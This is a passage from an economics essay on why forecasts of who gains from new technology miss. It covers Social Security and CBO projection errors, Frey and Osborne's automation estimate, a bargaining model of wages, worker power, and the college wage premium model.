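| Year the funds run out | 2034 | 2038 | 4 of the 26 years lost |
| Long-range balance, % of taxable pay | −2.84 | −2.14 | 25% |
| Annual balance in 2092, % of taxable pay | −4.32 | −3.70 | 14% |

The effect looks larger in the long-range balance because that measure gives nearer years more weight. Tax revenue would rise immediately, by 9 per cent in 2019, while the extra pensions that workers earned by paying more tax would build up over decades. In a separate estimate consistent with this, the actuaries calculated that Congress would close 28 per cent of the long-range gap if it raised the cap gradually from 2019, so that the tax covered 90 per cent of earnings from 2028.

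The rest has other causes. Brookings attributes the larger deficits between 1985 and 2023 to a weaker economy than the actuaries expected and to more disability claims, and does not mention inequality. Slow wage growth hurts the system because it reduces tax receipts immediately but lowers pensions only as new people retire.

Part of today's gap comes from how the actuaries measure solvency, which is over the next 75 years, rather than from forecasting error. In 1983 that window included many years of surplus before the baby boomers retired, and the actuaries already expected deficits from about 2025. Each year the window drops an early year and adds a late one with a deficit, so the measured gap would have grown even if every assumption had been correct.

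The forecast of inequality was therefore wrong, and that error accounts for between a seventh and a quarter of the shortfall, depending on the measure. The error on growth was an ordinary economic one, as was an earlier failure. In 1979 the trustees expected the programme to stay solvent through 2032, but in 1982, after two recessions, they projected that it would run out of money by July 1983.

The actuaries still assume a constant distribution. In their 2018 projections, the share of earnings under the cap falls slightly further and then stays at 82.5 per cent indefinitely.

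### The Congressional Budget Office and the labour share

The CBO regularly publishes a review of its own errors, which makes it the best-documented forecaster of the six. The edition of June 2023 covers forecasts made from 1976 to 2021, and CBO (2025) has since added the Survey of Professional Forecasters to the comparison. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive average means that the forecasts were too high. For five-year forecasts CBO reports, in percentage points:

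| Forecast | Average error | Typical size of error, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of total wages and salaries, a year | +0.9 | 1.3 |
| Growth of output in money terms, a year | +0.7 | 1.1 |
| Growth of output after inflation, a year | +0.2 | 0.8 |
| Change in wages and salaries as a share of output | +0.1 | 0.3 |

The Congressional Budget Office lists the decline in labour's share of income as one of seven main sources of its forecast errors. The share fell in the early 2000s because pay did not keep up with output. Forecasters expected wages and salaries to keep growing at their historical average rate and the share to level off or return to its old level, so their wage forecasts were too high. The agency considers the causes of the decline only partly understood.

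However, roughly three quarters of the overestimate of wages came from overestimating output, and only the rest from overestimating labour's share of it. Wage growth equals output growth plus any growth in wages' share of output. Over nearly the same years, the wage forecasts were too high by 0.9 points a year and the output forecasts by 0.7, which leaves about 0.2 points for the share. The last row of the table implies almost the same figure. Wages and salaries are a little over 40 per cent of output, so an error of 0.1 points in that share is about 0.2 per cent of the wage bill. The CBO warns that errors in different variables are hard to compare, because some vary much more than others.

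Technology accounts for some of the errors in output forecasts. Growth in output per hour changed pace around 1974, 1997 and 2006, and forecasters missed each turn. After 1974 they were too optimistic, because most expected the trend of earlier decades to continue. After 1997, when information technology pushed productivity growth above 3 per cent a year, they were too pessimistic for several years.

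Some errors in forecasts of labour's share had little to do with technology. Between 1989 and 1994 forecasters overestimated workers' total pay, partly because premiums for employer health insurance rose and fewer employees enrolled. Employers' contributions count as pay, so lower enrolment reduced the labour share.

CBO still expects the labour share to recover. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2025) projects that wages and salaries will rise from 42.6 per cent of output in 2024 to an average of 43.6 per cent in 2030–2035, while domestic profits fall from 11.4 to 9.5 per cent. So far, the broader official measure of the labour share has instead fallen to its lowest level on record.

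### Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two researchers at Oxford, estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Atlanta Fed's *Opportunity Occupations and the Future of Work* (2020) gives the rest of the split as 19 per cent at medium risk and 33 per cent at low risk. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, set out how Frey and Osborne arrived at the figure:

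1. Frey and Osborne met a group of machine-learning experts and labelled 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. Of the 70, 37 got a 1.
2. They chose nine job characteristics from a US government database to represent three obstacles to automation: handling awkward objects, creative intelligence and social intelligence. A statistical model then estimated how these characteristics related to the labels.
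3. They used the model to give each of 702 occupations a probability of automation.
4. They counted every worker in an occupation with a probability of 0.7 or more as being at high risk.

Frey and Osborne's technical forecast covers capability, the first of the five steps between a technology and people's incomes. It leaves out cost, adoption and the demand for new kinds of work. They wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", but elsewhere in the paper they wrote that occupations with a high probability of automation were likely to be replaced by computers relatively soon.

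Many readers took the figure as a forecast of job losses. *Unfortunately Technology Will Not Eliminate Many Jobs* (2017), an article attacking the study from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes it as a warning that technology would destroy 47 per cent of American jobs in 20 years. Even the Bureau of Labor Statistics refers in one place to a forecast of a 47 per cent decline in the total number of jobs.

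The figure is hard to score as a technical forecast because Frey and Osborne gave no firm date. Coelli and Borland doubt some of the labels. The experts marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although much of their work is interpreting an organisation's records and interviewing its staff. But computers can now write, draw and program, so creative work has been less of an obstacle to automation than Frey and Osborne assumed.

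The 47 per cent figure did badly as a jobs forecast in its first years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics examined 27 occupations that well-known writings on automation had used as examples of vulnerable jobs. Employment in those occupations rose 7.5 per cent between 2008 and 2018, compared with 6.6 per cent for all jobs. Losing 47 per cent of jobs in 20 years would mean losing about a quarter every decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15 per cent of occupations, which had held 9 per cent of jobs, shrank that fast.

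Coelli and Borland tested a weaker claim, that occupations with higher scores had at least done worse than the others between 2013 and 2018. Once they accounted for whether a job was routine and whether it was manual, as economists already did, the scores explained nothing more. Both checks stop at 2018, before the present generation of AI systems, and count jobs, not pay.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics had made a much better forecast, projecting that employment in these occupations would grow 7.8 per cent between 2008 and 2018, 0.3 points from the outcome. Its projections for single occupations were much less accurate. It had figures for 26 of the 27 and got the direction of change right in 16, with an average error of about 15 percentage points. It expected the number of telemarketers to fall by 11 per cent, but the number fell by 51 per cent. It expected the number of labourers and freight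 handlers to fall slightly, but the number rose by 28 per cent.

These errors largely cancelled out in the total, so a forecaster could know fairly well how many people would work in a large group of threatened jobs without knowing which workers would keep their jobs. The second question matters more to the workers.

### The six cases side by side

Only some of the cases combine a good technical forecast with a bad distributional one. Marx and Engels fit that pattern, as do Kuznets's readers after 1980. Simon got the distribution right and the technology wrong. In the Social Security and CBO cases, forecasters missed both output and its division, and the error in output did more damage. Several of the mistaken distributional forecasts extended past patterns into the future. Engels had seen decades of stagnant wages, Kuznets had seen incomes converge, and the CBO expected labour's share to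 settle or return to its historical average.

| Forecast | Technology or output | Who gains | Size of the distributional miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and Engels, 1840s | Right: output per worker rose 90% in 1840–1900 | Wrong after about 1840 | Real wages rose 123%, against no rise or a fall |
| Kuznets and his readers, from 1955 | Right: growth and the move off the land continued | Right until about 1980, then wrong | Earnings rose 46% for the top tenth and 20% for the rest, 1990–2017 |
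| *The Triple Revolution*, 1964 | Wrong: productivity growth roughly halved after 1973 | Wrong, but the condition for it never arrived | Unemployment fell to 3.5% |
| National commission, 1966 | Right until 1974 | Right about jobs | Small |
| Simon, 1958–1966 | Far too early: the chess forecast by 29 years | Right about jobs, too hopeful about pay | Pay lagged productivity by about 0.6 points a year, 1973–1990 |
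| Social Security actuaries, 1983 | Too optimistic about the economy | Wrong: taxed share fell from 90% to 82.7% | A seventh to a quarter of the shortfall |
| CBO, five-year forecasts | Output growth too high by 0.7 points a year | Labour's share too high | About 0.2 of the 0.9-point yearly error in wages |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | No firm date, so hard to score | Not a jobs forecast, though many read it as one | Jobs in 27 "vulnerable" occupations rose 7.5%, 2008–2018 |
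| Bureau of Labor Statistics, for 2008–2018 | Not a technical forecast | Right for the group, poor for single occupations | 0.3 points for the group, about 15 for the average occupation |

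## The view that institutions and bargaining power decide who gains

Several of the forecasters who misjudged pay had assumed that workers and employers would keep settling it in the same way. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson think that is a mistake. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue against the "productivity bandwagon", their name for the belief that workers benefit automatically when technology raises productivity. In their view, workers benefit when new technology makes it worth hiring more people and when workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain.

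Their example of both is the American car industry. Electrified factories such as Ford's Rouge plant made additional workers much more productive, and the United Auto Workers union, which struck in 1937, helped them secure a share of the proceeds. Medieval windmills also raised productivity, but the aristocracy and clergy kept the benefit because the peasants were forced labourers. On this view, forecasting who gains from a technology requires studying institutions and bargaining power as well as the technology itself.

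### How a bargain turns output into pay

Economists often describe pay as the result of a bargain. A worker and an employer both gain by staying together, and the amount they gain is the surplus: what the worker produces, minus the firm's other costs, minus what the worker could get elsewhere. The worker receives the outside option plus a share of the surplus:

wage = outside option + worker's share × (output − other costs − outside option)

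Bargaining power can be expressed as the worker's share of the surplus, from 0 to 1. At 0 the employer pays just enough to keep the worker from leaving, and at 1 the worker gets the whole surplus.

Suppose a worker produces 100 a day, the firm's other costs are 20, and the worker could get 50 elsewhere. The surplus is 30. If the worker gets 40% of it, or 12, the wage is 62. A machine then raises output to 130.

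| | Before the machine | Machine, same terms | Machine, weaker terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 130 | 130 |
| Other costs | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Outside option | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Surplus | 30 | 60 | 65 |
| Worker's share | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Wage | 62 | 74 | 58 |
| Left for the employer | 18 | 36 | 52 |

An engineer who predicted output of 130 would be exactly right in both cases, but the wage rises 19 per cent in one and falls 6 per cent in the other. Most of the difference comes from the worker's share. If that share fell to 0.2 while the outside option stayed at 50, the wage would be 62, the same as before the machine, and the employer would keep the whole gain. The drop in the outside option lowers the wage by another 4.

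Under this formula, if the worker's share is 0.4, an extra unit of output raises the wage by 0.4, while an extra unit on the outside option raises it by 0.6. Whenever the share is below a half, the outside option affects the wage more than output does, even for a forecaster who knows output precisely.

The productivity bandwagon, the idea that pay follows productivity, depends on offers elsewhere keeping pace and the worker's share staying the same. If every firm gets the machine, and output, other costs and the outside option all rise by 30 per cent, the surplus is 39. The wage is then the outside option of 65 plus the worker's 15.6 of the surplus, or 80.6, which is also 30 per cent higher.

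This simplified formula covers one worker and one firm, takes the job as given and measures output in money. If competition cut the price of the product, the surplus would shrink even with the terms of the bargain unchanged.

### Ricardo's change of mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* saying his opinion had changed considerably. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, suggest that events in the cotton industry persuaded him.

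Between the early eighteenth century and about 1795, machines cut the work needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton from more than 50,000 hours to about 300. Many spinners lost their work, but the cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, who still worked by hand at home. Former spinners took up weaving, which paid well. A forecaster relying on that experience would have expected weavers to adjust to the power loom as easily. Instead, handloom weavers' real earnings fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820, and they had no comparable trade to move into.

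The power loom cannot explain all of that fall. In the employment figures that Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce, factories employed only 11,000 weavers in 1820, while 240,000 people wove on handlooms, up by nearly half since 1801. Handloom weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, so newcomers probably pushed down pay before the machines did.

Acemoglu and Johnson also emphasise politics. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain together. Factory owners agreed not to hire people who had left another employer in the district. The historian E. P. Thompson argued that weavers also lost control over their hours and pace of work when they moved into factories, which weakened them further.

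However, spinners had no vote either, and they came through mechanisation much better. They could turn to weaving for work, while weavers had no comparable alternative. Political conditions were much the same in both episodes, so the difference depended heavily on the demand for cloth.

### What gives workers bargaining power

Unions raise the worker's share directly. *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (Stansbury and Summers, 2020) reports that most estimates put the pay of American union members in private firms 15 to 25 per cent above that of similar non-members. Unions can also help people who never join. After the carmakers' 1950 settlement known as the Treaty of Detroit, non-union firms in some industries matched the rises in union contracts, partly to discourage their own staff from organising.

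A minimum wage sets a lower limit on the wage that bargaining can produce. If the formula gives 58 and the legal minimum is 60, the worker gets 60, as long as the employer keeps the job. Congress sets the American federal minimum in dollars, so its buying power falls when prices rise and Congress doesn't raise it. The minimum rose to $7.25 in 2009 and had lost about a sixth of its buying power ten years later.

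Employers have more power when workers have few other places to work. A nurse in a town with one hospital has worse alternatives than a nurse in a city with ten, and a contract that forbids her to join a competitor limits her further. But this power has not clearly grown in the United States. Stansbury and Summers cite research showing that most workers' local labour markets have become less concentrated among a few employers in recent decades, and the internet has made it easier to look for jobs.

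Ownership matters because whoever owns the machine keeps what is left after wages. In 1780 British cotton spinners complained to Parliament that the poor owned the small spinning jennies, while the rich owned the patent machines used in factories. In the example above, a worker who owned the machine would take home 110 a day before paying for it, instead of 74 or 58. Ownership now matters for workers' knowledge too. Some firms train AI systems on recordings of how their best employees work, and those employees usually do not own the resulting systems.

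Pay also depends on custom. Firms that employ their own cleaners and guards often pay them more than the going rate, because a wide gap between colleagues looks unfair. If the firm hires a contractor instead, nobody compares the cleaner with the engineer. The share of American security workers employed by business-services firms rose from under 10 per cent in 1970 to 35 per cent by 2015. Studies that Stansbury and Summers review found that outsourced cleaners and guards lost part of their pay advantage, which can happen without any change in the technology where they work.

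### The decline of worker power in the United States

Stansbury and Summers tried to measure how much American workers had lost. They use the term "labour rents" for pay above what a worker would get without any bargaining power. Private-sector union membership had fallen from about a third in the 1950s to 6 per cent in 2019, but they wanted a figure for the whole economy, so they estimated it from wages:

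1. They compared the pay of workers with similar education, occupations and locations who differed in whether they had union contracts, which industry they worked in, or how large their employer was.
2. They treated these pay gaps as evidence of rents. For industries they counted only half the gap, because a well-paid industry may attract abler people or offer less pleasant work.
3. They multiplied the gaps by the pay of the workers concerned and added up the results for each year.

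By this measure, labour rents fell from 12 per cent of non-financial companies' value added in the early 1980s to 6 per cent in the 2010s, which more than accounts for the fall in those companies' labour share. A forecast made in 1982 that assumed stable bargaining power would have overestimated workers' share of company income by six percentage points.

Most industries where workers lost a lot of rents also saw large increases in profits between 1987 and 2016, which suggests that competition did not destroy the rents and leave less for anyone to share. Workers' pay also became less closely tied to their industry's success. Among manufacturing industries, the link between value added per worker and pay was about half as strong in 2000–2011 as in the 1960s and 1970s.

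In earlier work, Stansbury and Summers found that faster productivity growth across the whole economy still went with faster pay growth, almost one for one. A forecaster could therefore be right that an extra point of productivity growth helps workers, and still be wrong about pay because bargaining power was falling at the same time.

Steven Davis, an economist at the University of Chicago who commented on the paper, accepted that most workers had lost rents but doubted the size of the shift from labour to capital. The wage survey behind the estimate cuts off very high earnings, and a growing number of people decline to answer it. By 2015 it lacked earnings data for 43 per cent of workers. If executives and bankers gained the rents that other employees lost, total labour rents could have stayed the same while most workers became worse off. This is a serious problem for forecasting the labour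 share but matters less for forecasting typical pay.

Davis also thought that technology and foreign competition had done more to weaken workers than Stansbury and Summers thought. Production workers in manufacturing, who were heavily unionised, fell from 16.3 per cent of non-farm employees in 1977 to 6 per cent in 2016. He estimated that this shift would explain 17 to 25 per cent of the fall in private-sector union membership. Stansbury and Summers replied that membership fell at nearly the same proportional rate in construction, retail and other industries with very different exposure to technology and trade.

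Monitoring technology can also change workers' bargaining power. Employers who cannot watch everyone sometimes pay more than necessary so that workers value their jobs. Cheap cameras and vehicle tracking give employers less reason to do this. Davis points out that economists had hardly studied how such tools affect pay. If the effect is large, a forecaster could learn something about bargaining power by studying the technology itself, and institutions and technology are less separate than they must be for the argument to hold.

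### Machines that replace workers and machines that assist them

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Johnson and their MIT colleague David Autor argue that firms can use the same technical abilities in ways that have opposite effects on pay. They imagine three AI tools for the 161,000 Americans who maintain aircraft, whose median pay is $79,000:

- The first tool tells an untrained person what to do at each step. Airlines no longer need certified mechanics, so the pay falls even if the airlines hire more people.
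- The second tool helps trained mechanics to diagnose difficult faults. It makes their knowledge more useful, although junior mechanics may now compete with senior ones for the hardest work.
- The third tool trains aircraft mechanics to repair spacecraft, a new kind of work that few people can do.

All three would raise productivity. Acemoglu and colleagues think only technologies that create new expert work are clearly good for workers, because machines that speed up existing work may also lower the price of that work. A forecaster could predict that AI will be able to diagnose engine faults without knowing which tool an airline will buy.

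Firms may prefer to replace workers even when the replacement is less productive. The worker in the earlier example produced 100 and earned 62, leaving the employer 18 after other costs of 20. If a machine lets anyone do the job but cuts output to 95, the employer can pay the outside option of 50 and keep 25. Profit rises by 7 even though output falls by 5. An engineer comparing the output of the two methods would expect the firm to reject the machine. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo found that firms do aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

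Taxes also push firms to automate. Acemoglu and colleagues say the American tax code taxes hiring people much more heavily than buying software to replace them. Managers in conflict with a union may also automate to depend less on its members. So bargaining power influences both adoption, the third step between a technology and people's incomes, and the final division of the gains.

Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but in 2023 they went on strike partly over AI, which threatened to lower the market value of their ability to write stories. Both technologies automated some of their work, so counting the tasks each could perform would not have explained why writers reacted differently.

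### Why forecasters miss these changes

The simplest reason forecasts of who benefits miss is that they assume institutions will stay the same. In the example, a forecaster who kept the bargaining terms fixed would predict a wage of 74, which would be 28 per cent too high if those terms weakened. Forecasters can still have good reason to make this assumption. The Congressional Budget Office bases its main projections on existing law, because a public body that guessed what Congress would do next would soon look partisan. But workers' position can weaken even under existing law, as it does when prices rise and the minimum wage stays the same.

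Institutions can also change suddenly. The 1937 car strike and the 1981 strike by American air traffic controllers, more than 11,000 of whom President Reagan dismissed, do not look like parts of a gradual trend. Extending a trend was the most successful method in the largest scored collection of old forecasts, but it works poorly on events like these.

The decline of American unions, however, was fairly gradual. Private-sector membership fell from about a third of workers in the mid-1950s to 24 per cent in 1973. A forecaster who expected it to keep shrinking at the same proportional rate would have predicted 10 or 11 per cent by 2019. The actual figure was 6 per cent, but that forecast would have been much closer than one that assumed no further decline. Forecasters could therefore have predicted at least some institutional change with the same crude methods they use for technology.

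People who expect to lose from a technology will try to change the rules, and it is hard to predict whether they will succeed. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people, many of them angry about weavers' conditions, gathered in Manchester to demand political reform. Troops broke up the meeting, killing several people, and Parliament did not extend the vote until 1832, too late to help most handloom weavers. Well-placed groups tend to do better. The American Medical Association has for decades resisted nurse practitioners' efforts to take on more of doctors' work. A tool that let nurses make more diagnoses might therefore change pay less than one would expect from what it can do.

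### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A warning about who will lose can persuade people to prevent the loss. The sociologist Robert Merton suggested in 1936 that Marx's prediction of growing misery had helped to stop it from happening, because socialist agitation encouraged workers to organise and bargain together. How much this mattered is unclear, since Allen attributes the later recovery in British wages mainly to investment.

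Social Security is a clearer case. In 1982 the trustees projected that the money would run out within months. Congress changed the law before that happened. On a strict count the projection failed, but it assumed the existing law would stay in place, so it was never tested. The current projection that the funds will run out in 2034 could fail in the same way.

This problem affects distributional forecasts more than technical ones. A forecast that solar panels will become cheap may encourage investors and so help it come true, and few people will campaign to keep panels expensive. A forecast that a particular group will lose its livelihood gives that group a reason to act. If the group protects itself, the forecaster appears to have been too gloomy, so old warnings will understate how well people understood the danger.

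Forecasts can also bring about the result they describe. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that companies expecting AI to outperform people at most work within a few years may see no reason to build tools that assist workers. These companies would instead invest in replacing workers, who would lose ground partly because managers believed the forecast. The three economists doubt that such AI is close, so they think this belief is doing harm.

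### Whether the view can improve forecasts

If nobody can predict politics, an account based on power may explain every missed forecast afterwards without preventing the next one. Its supporters can say that workers became weaker when wages lag and stronger when wages rise. Stansbury and Summers guard against this by measuring rents separately from profits and the labour share, but their measure is based on pay, and their study covers decades that were over when they wrote it. An out-of-sample test would have to start from bargaining power in some past year, predict how it would change, and forecast pay from that.

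Other critics doubt that governments can use the theory to steer technology. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, Gans complains that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson never make clear what "pro-worker AI" means. *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the effects of technology on jobs depend on millions of business decisions that planners in Washington cannot foresee.

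Acemoglu and Johnson argue that who gains from a technology is a choice. They point to renewable electricity, which became far cheaper after public pressure and government support directed investment towards it. This is good evidence that policy can speed up a technology, but weaker evidence that it can determine how much of the gain reaches workers, because solar power could become cheap without anyone settling how installers and their employers would divide the proceeds.

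A more useful reply for a forecaster is to make conditional forecasts. Acemoglu and Johnson's statements about AI mostly take this form. Acemoglu and Johnson expect workers to share more of the gains if firms use AI to create new tasks, and less if firms use it mainly for automation and surveillance. The numbers in the earlier example show what such a forecast can add. Without the machine, the weaker bargaining terms would give a wage of 52:

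| Wage | Old terms | Weaker terms |
|---|---|---|
| Without the machine | 62 | 52 |
| With the machine | 74 | 58 |

The machine raises the wage by 12 on the old terms and by 6 on the weaker ones. The weaker terms lower it by 10 without the machine and by 16 with it. A forecaster who cannot predict the next labour law can still say that the wage will probably lie between 58 and 74, and that weaker terms would lower it by more than the machine raises it. That is less precise than predicting 74, but it shows the reader which error is most likely to matter. The forecaster can also watch union membership, the minimum wage and outsourcing, and revise the forecast as these change.

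Even a forecaster who knows what institutions will exist has to make assumptions about the economy. In 1800, someone who knew that British workers would remain without votes or legal unions for decades would have had reason to worry about weavers' pay. To judge how far it would fall, they would also have needed to know how many people would take up weaving, how much cloth customers would buy as it became cheaper, and what other work would appear.

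## The view that market responses decide, and are hard to predict

Many economists think market responses matter more than politics or bargaining in deciding who gains from a technology. On this view, a group's pay depends mainly on how many people can do its work, how much customers want what it produces, and how easily employers can replace its workers. A new technology changes all three, and in response students choose different courses, customers buy more of whatever has become cheaper, and rival firms copy the technology and cut their prices.

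Market responses can outweigh a technology's direct effect. Economists can usually measure them only after they have happened, and the measurements go out of date. The college wage premium is both the best evidence for this view and the subject of its best-documented forecasting failure.

### Graduates' pay as a race between supply and demand

The college wage premium has both fallen and risen. *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987* (Katz and Murphy, 1992) reports that among Americans in their first five years of work, college graduates earned 1.61 times as much as high school graduates in 1969, 1.44 times as much in 1979 and 1.82 times as much in 1987. The premium fell in the 1970s as the number of graduates grew unusually fast, even though technology did not go backwards.

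Katz and Murphy proposed that employers' demand for graduates rises steadily because new technology favours educated workers, while the supply of graduates grows quickly in some decades and slowly in others. The graduate wage premium falls when supply grows faster than demand and rises when supply lags. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen had described this in 1974 as a race between education and technology.

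The model assumes that employers pay each group what an extra hour of its work adds to output, so a scarce group earns more. This leads to an equation:

log (graduate pay ÷ high school pay) = constant + *b* × years − (1 ÷ *σ*) × log (graduate labour ÷ high school labour)

Here *b* is how much growing demand would raise the premium each year if supply stayed constant, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups. The higher *σ* is, the less an increase in the number of graduates reduces their relative pay.

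Katz and Murphy estimated the equation from 25 yearly surveys covering about 1.4 million workers. They found that *b* was 0.033 and 1 ÷ *σ* was 0.709, which makes the elasticity about 1.4. If the ratio of graduate to high school labour rises by 10 per cent, the relative pay of graduates falls by about 6.5 per cent. If relative supply doesn't change, the premium rises by 3.3 log points (about 3.4 per cent) a year. The premium stays constant if relative supply grows by about 4.7 per cent a year. Between 1963 and 1987 relative supply grew by about 4.5 per cent a year, and the premium ended the period somewhat higher than it began.

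The two economists were sceptical of an elasticity drawn from 25 observations that were not independent. They therefore also assumed different elasticities and calculated how demand must have moved to produce the observed wages. An elasticity of 0.5 implied that demand grew fairly steadily, while an elasticity of 4 implied that it slowed in the 1970s and accelerated sharply in the 1980s. Both histories fit the same wages, so they could not tell from the data alone whether the computer had already changed the demand for graduates.

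### The forecast after 1992

The model predicted well for five years beyond its original data, then failed. Autor (2018), in *Comment on "Recent Flattening in the Higher Education Wage Premium"*, fitted the equation to the years up to 1992 and projected the premium to 2012. Graduates' relative pay was projected to rise by 30.4 log points (36 per cent), but it rose by 11.6 (12 per cent).

This was a generous test because Autor used the actual supply of graduates in each year, which a forecaster in 1992 would also have had to predict. The error therefore came from the other parts of the equation, the demand trend and the elasticity. When Autor fitted a single trend to all the years from 1963 to 2012, the estimated elasticity was 3.3, more than twice the original estimate.

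Autor, Lawrence Katz and Melissa Kearney had already met the problem in 2008, and dealt with it by letting the demand trend slow down after 1992. Francis (2026), in *Specification Searching in the Race between Education and Technology*, repeated their calculation and obtained a supply coefficient of −0.642, a trend of 0.029 a year and a change in the trend of −0.010 a year after 1992. The effect of that last number is easy to calculate. If relative supply grows by 2 log points a year, the premium changes over 20 years by:

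- without the slowdown: 20 × (0.029 − 0.642 × 0.02) = 0.32, or 32 log points
- with the slowdown: 20 × (0.019 − 0.642 × 0.02) = 0.12, or 12 log points

Nobody can observe the demand trend directly, and lowering it by one log point a year removes more than three fifths of the predicted rise. For education to have the same effect, relative supply would have to grow by about 3.6 log points a year instead of 2.

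The next table applies four sets of estimates to the same question, with supply growing at 2 or at 4 log points a year.

| Estimates | Effect of supply | Demand trend a year | Change in premium over 20 years, supply +2 a year | Supply +4 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and Murphy, 1963–1987 | −0.709 | 0.033 | +38 | +9 |
| Francis's replication, trend before 1992 | −0.642 | 0.029 | +32 | +7 |
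| Francis's replication, trend after 1992 | −0.642 | 0.019 | +12 | −13 |
| Autor, single trend, 1963–2012 | −0.302 | 0.0151 | +18 | +6 |

All four agree that more graduates would lower the premium, but they disagree about how much. Doubling the growth of supply lowers the premium by about 26 log points on Francis's replicated figures and 12 on Autor's single-trend estimate, so a government that expanded its universities to reduce inequality could misjudge the effect by a factor of two.

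### The dispute over refitting

Francis, an economic historian, argues that economists have repeatedly saved the model by changing it after it failed, as they did by adding the 1992 change of trend. In *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), Claudia Goldin and Katz took the data back to 1914. The equation fitted those earlier years badly, so they allowed the demand trend to change in 1959 as well as 1992 and made a special adjustment for 1949. The revised equation closely fitted the years up to 2005. Francis extended the data to 2023 and found that this equation, too, projected a surge in the premium, but the premium hardly moved.

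He measures the failure with the out-of-sample *R*², which compares a forecast's squared errors with those of a constant equal to the average of the actual outcomes. A score of zero means the two are equally good. Goldin and Katz's equation scored −43.71 for 2006 to 2023, so its squared errors were almost 45 times as large as the constant's. This benchmark is harsh, because no forecaster in 2005 could have known the average premium of the next 18 years, and the premium moved so little that almost any predicted trend would have scored very badly. The fairer criticism is that assuming no change would have worked better.

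Francis also finds that the book's statistics don't match its argument. Goldin and Katz wrote that demand for educated workers grew at a similar pace throughout the twentieth century, so changes in education explained most of the changes in the premium. But in their preferred equation, demand grew by 1.5 per cent a year before 1959, 4.4 per cent from then until 1992 and 3.0 per cent after that. Francis calculates that the supply of graduates accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in the premium, and the demand trends and their breaks for about 80 per cent.

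His most serious objection is that the estimated supply effect may not be real, because two series that both drift over time can look related even if neither affects the other. When Francis compared yearly changes instead of levels, a 1 per cent rise in relative supply went with a fall of only 0.05 per cent in relative pay, which he could not distinguish from zero. The model requires a fall of around 0.6 per cent. However, this test captures only the immediate effect of supply on pay, and would miss most of the effect if employers took several years to adjust pay. Francis acknowledges that some of his other tests also have little power to detect a real relationship in 61 yearly observations.

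Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020) had defended the model six years earlier in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*. Using data from 1914 to 2017, they estimated the elasticity at 1.62 and found that a model with steady demand growth and uneven supply growth still fit the long history of the premium well. Relative supply grew by 3.1 per cent a year between 1939 and 1979 and by 2.1 per cent a year from then until 2017. They attribute 62 per cent of the difference in the premium's growth between the two periods to that slowdown.

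They also offered evidence that does not depend on the equation. Firms and industries kept hiring a larger share of graduates even as graduates became more expensive, which is hard to explain unless demand was rising. Studies of broadband access and of tax incentives for information technology found that both shifted employment towards graduates. Lewis (2025), in *Real Work*, summarises work by Liu and colleagues, who measured workers' exposure to new technology over almost two centuries and found that twentieth-century technology consistently raised demand for occupations that required more education.

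This evidence supports the direction of the demand trend, but a forecast also needs its size, and the defenders acknowledge trouble explaining it. Autor and colleagues called the slowdown in demand from the early 1990s puzzling. In his 2018 comment, Autor described a later version of the model, with a smoothly slowing trend, as "simple reverse engineering". He wrote that economists added this flexibility "because the data demanded it, not because the theory suggested it". Refitting a model is a reasonable way to describe the past, but it doesn't help a forecaster, who needs to know about a change of trend before it happens.

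### Why the premium stopped rising

Economists still disagree about why the forecast was wrong. In the most recent estimates, *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (2025), Bengali, Valletta and Zhao fitted a more detailed model, with separate groups by age and sex, to the years from 1961 to 1996. By 2023 the model overstated the premium by about 25 log points. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers rose from 2.5 in the early years to 6.0 in the late years. If that is right, the two groups have become much easier to substitute for each other, and a forecaster who measured the elasticity correctly in the 1990s would have been using an outdated estimate by the 2010s.

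Bengali and colleagues attribute most of the stagnation to slower growth in demand for graduates. For the years after 2004, Autor gives more weight to the supply of graduates, which accelerated. He calculates that if supply had kept growing at its earlier pace, the premium would have risen by 5.5 log points between 2004 and 2012 instead of 1.7. He dates the slowdown in demand to about 1992, whereas Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand date it to about 2000, when firms had finished much of their investment in computers. Valletta (2018), in *Recent Flattening in the Higher Education Wage Premium*, suggests that technology displaced some middle-ranking jobs that graduates used to take, and that people with advanced degrees began competing for lower-ranking jobs.

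If demand for graduates slowed in 1992, it did so just before American investment in information technology rose extraordinarily fast. A forecaster who had foreseen the internet and the office computer would have had good reason to expect demand to accelerate, and so would have forecast graduates' pay less accurately than one who had not foreseen them.

The premium has also become a poorer guide to overall inequality. Changes in the pay attached to education explained 75 per cent of the rise in American wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 33 per cent between 2000 and 2023, according to slides that accompany Katz's *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*. Katz concluded in 2025 that the model remains relevant but needs adjusting for this century.

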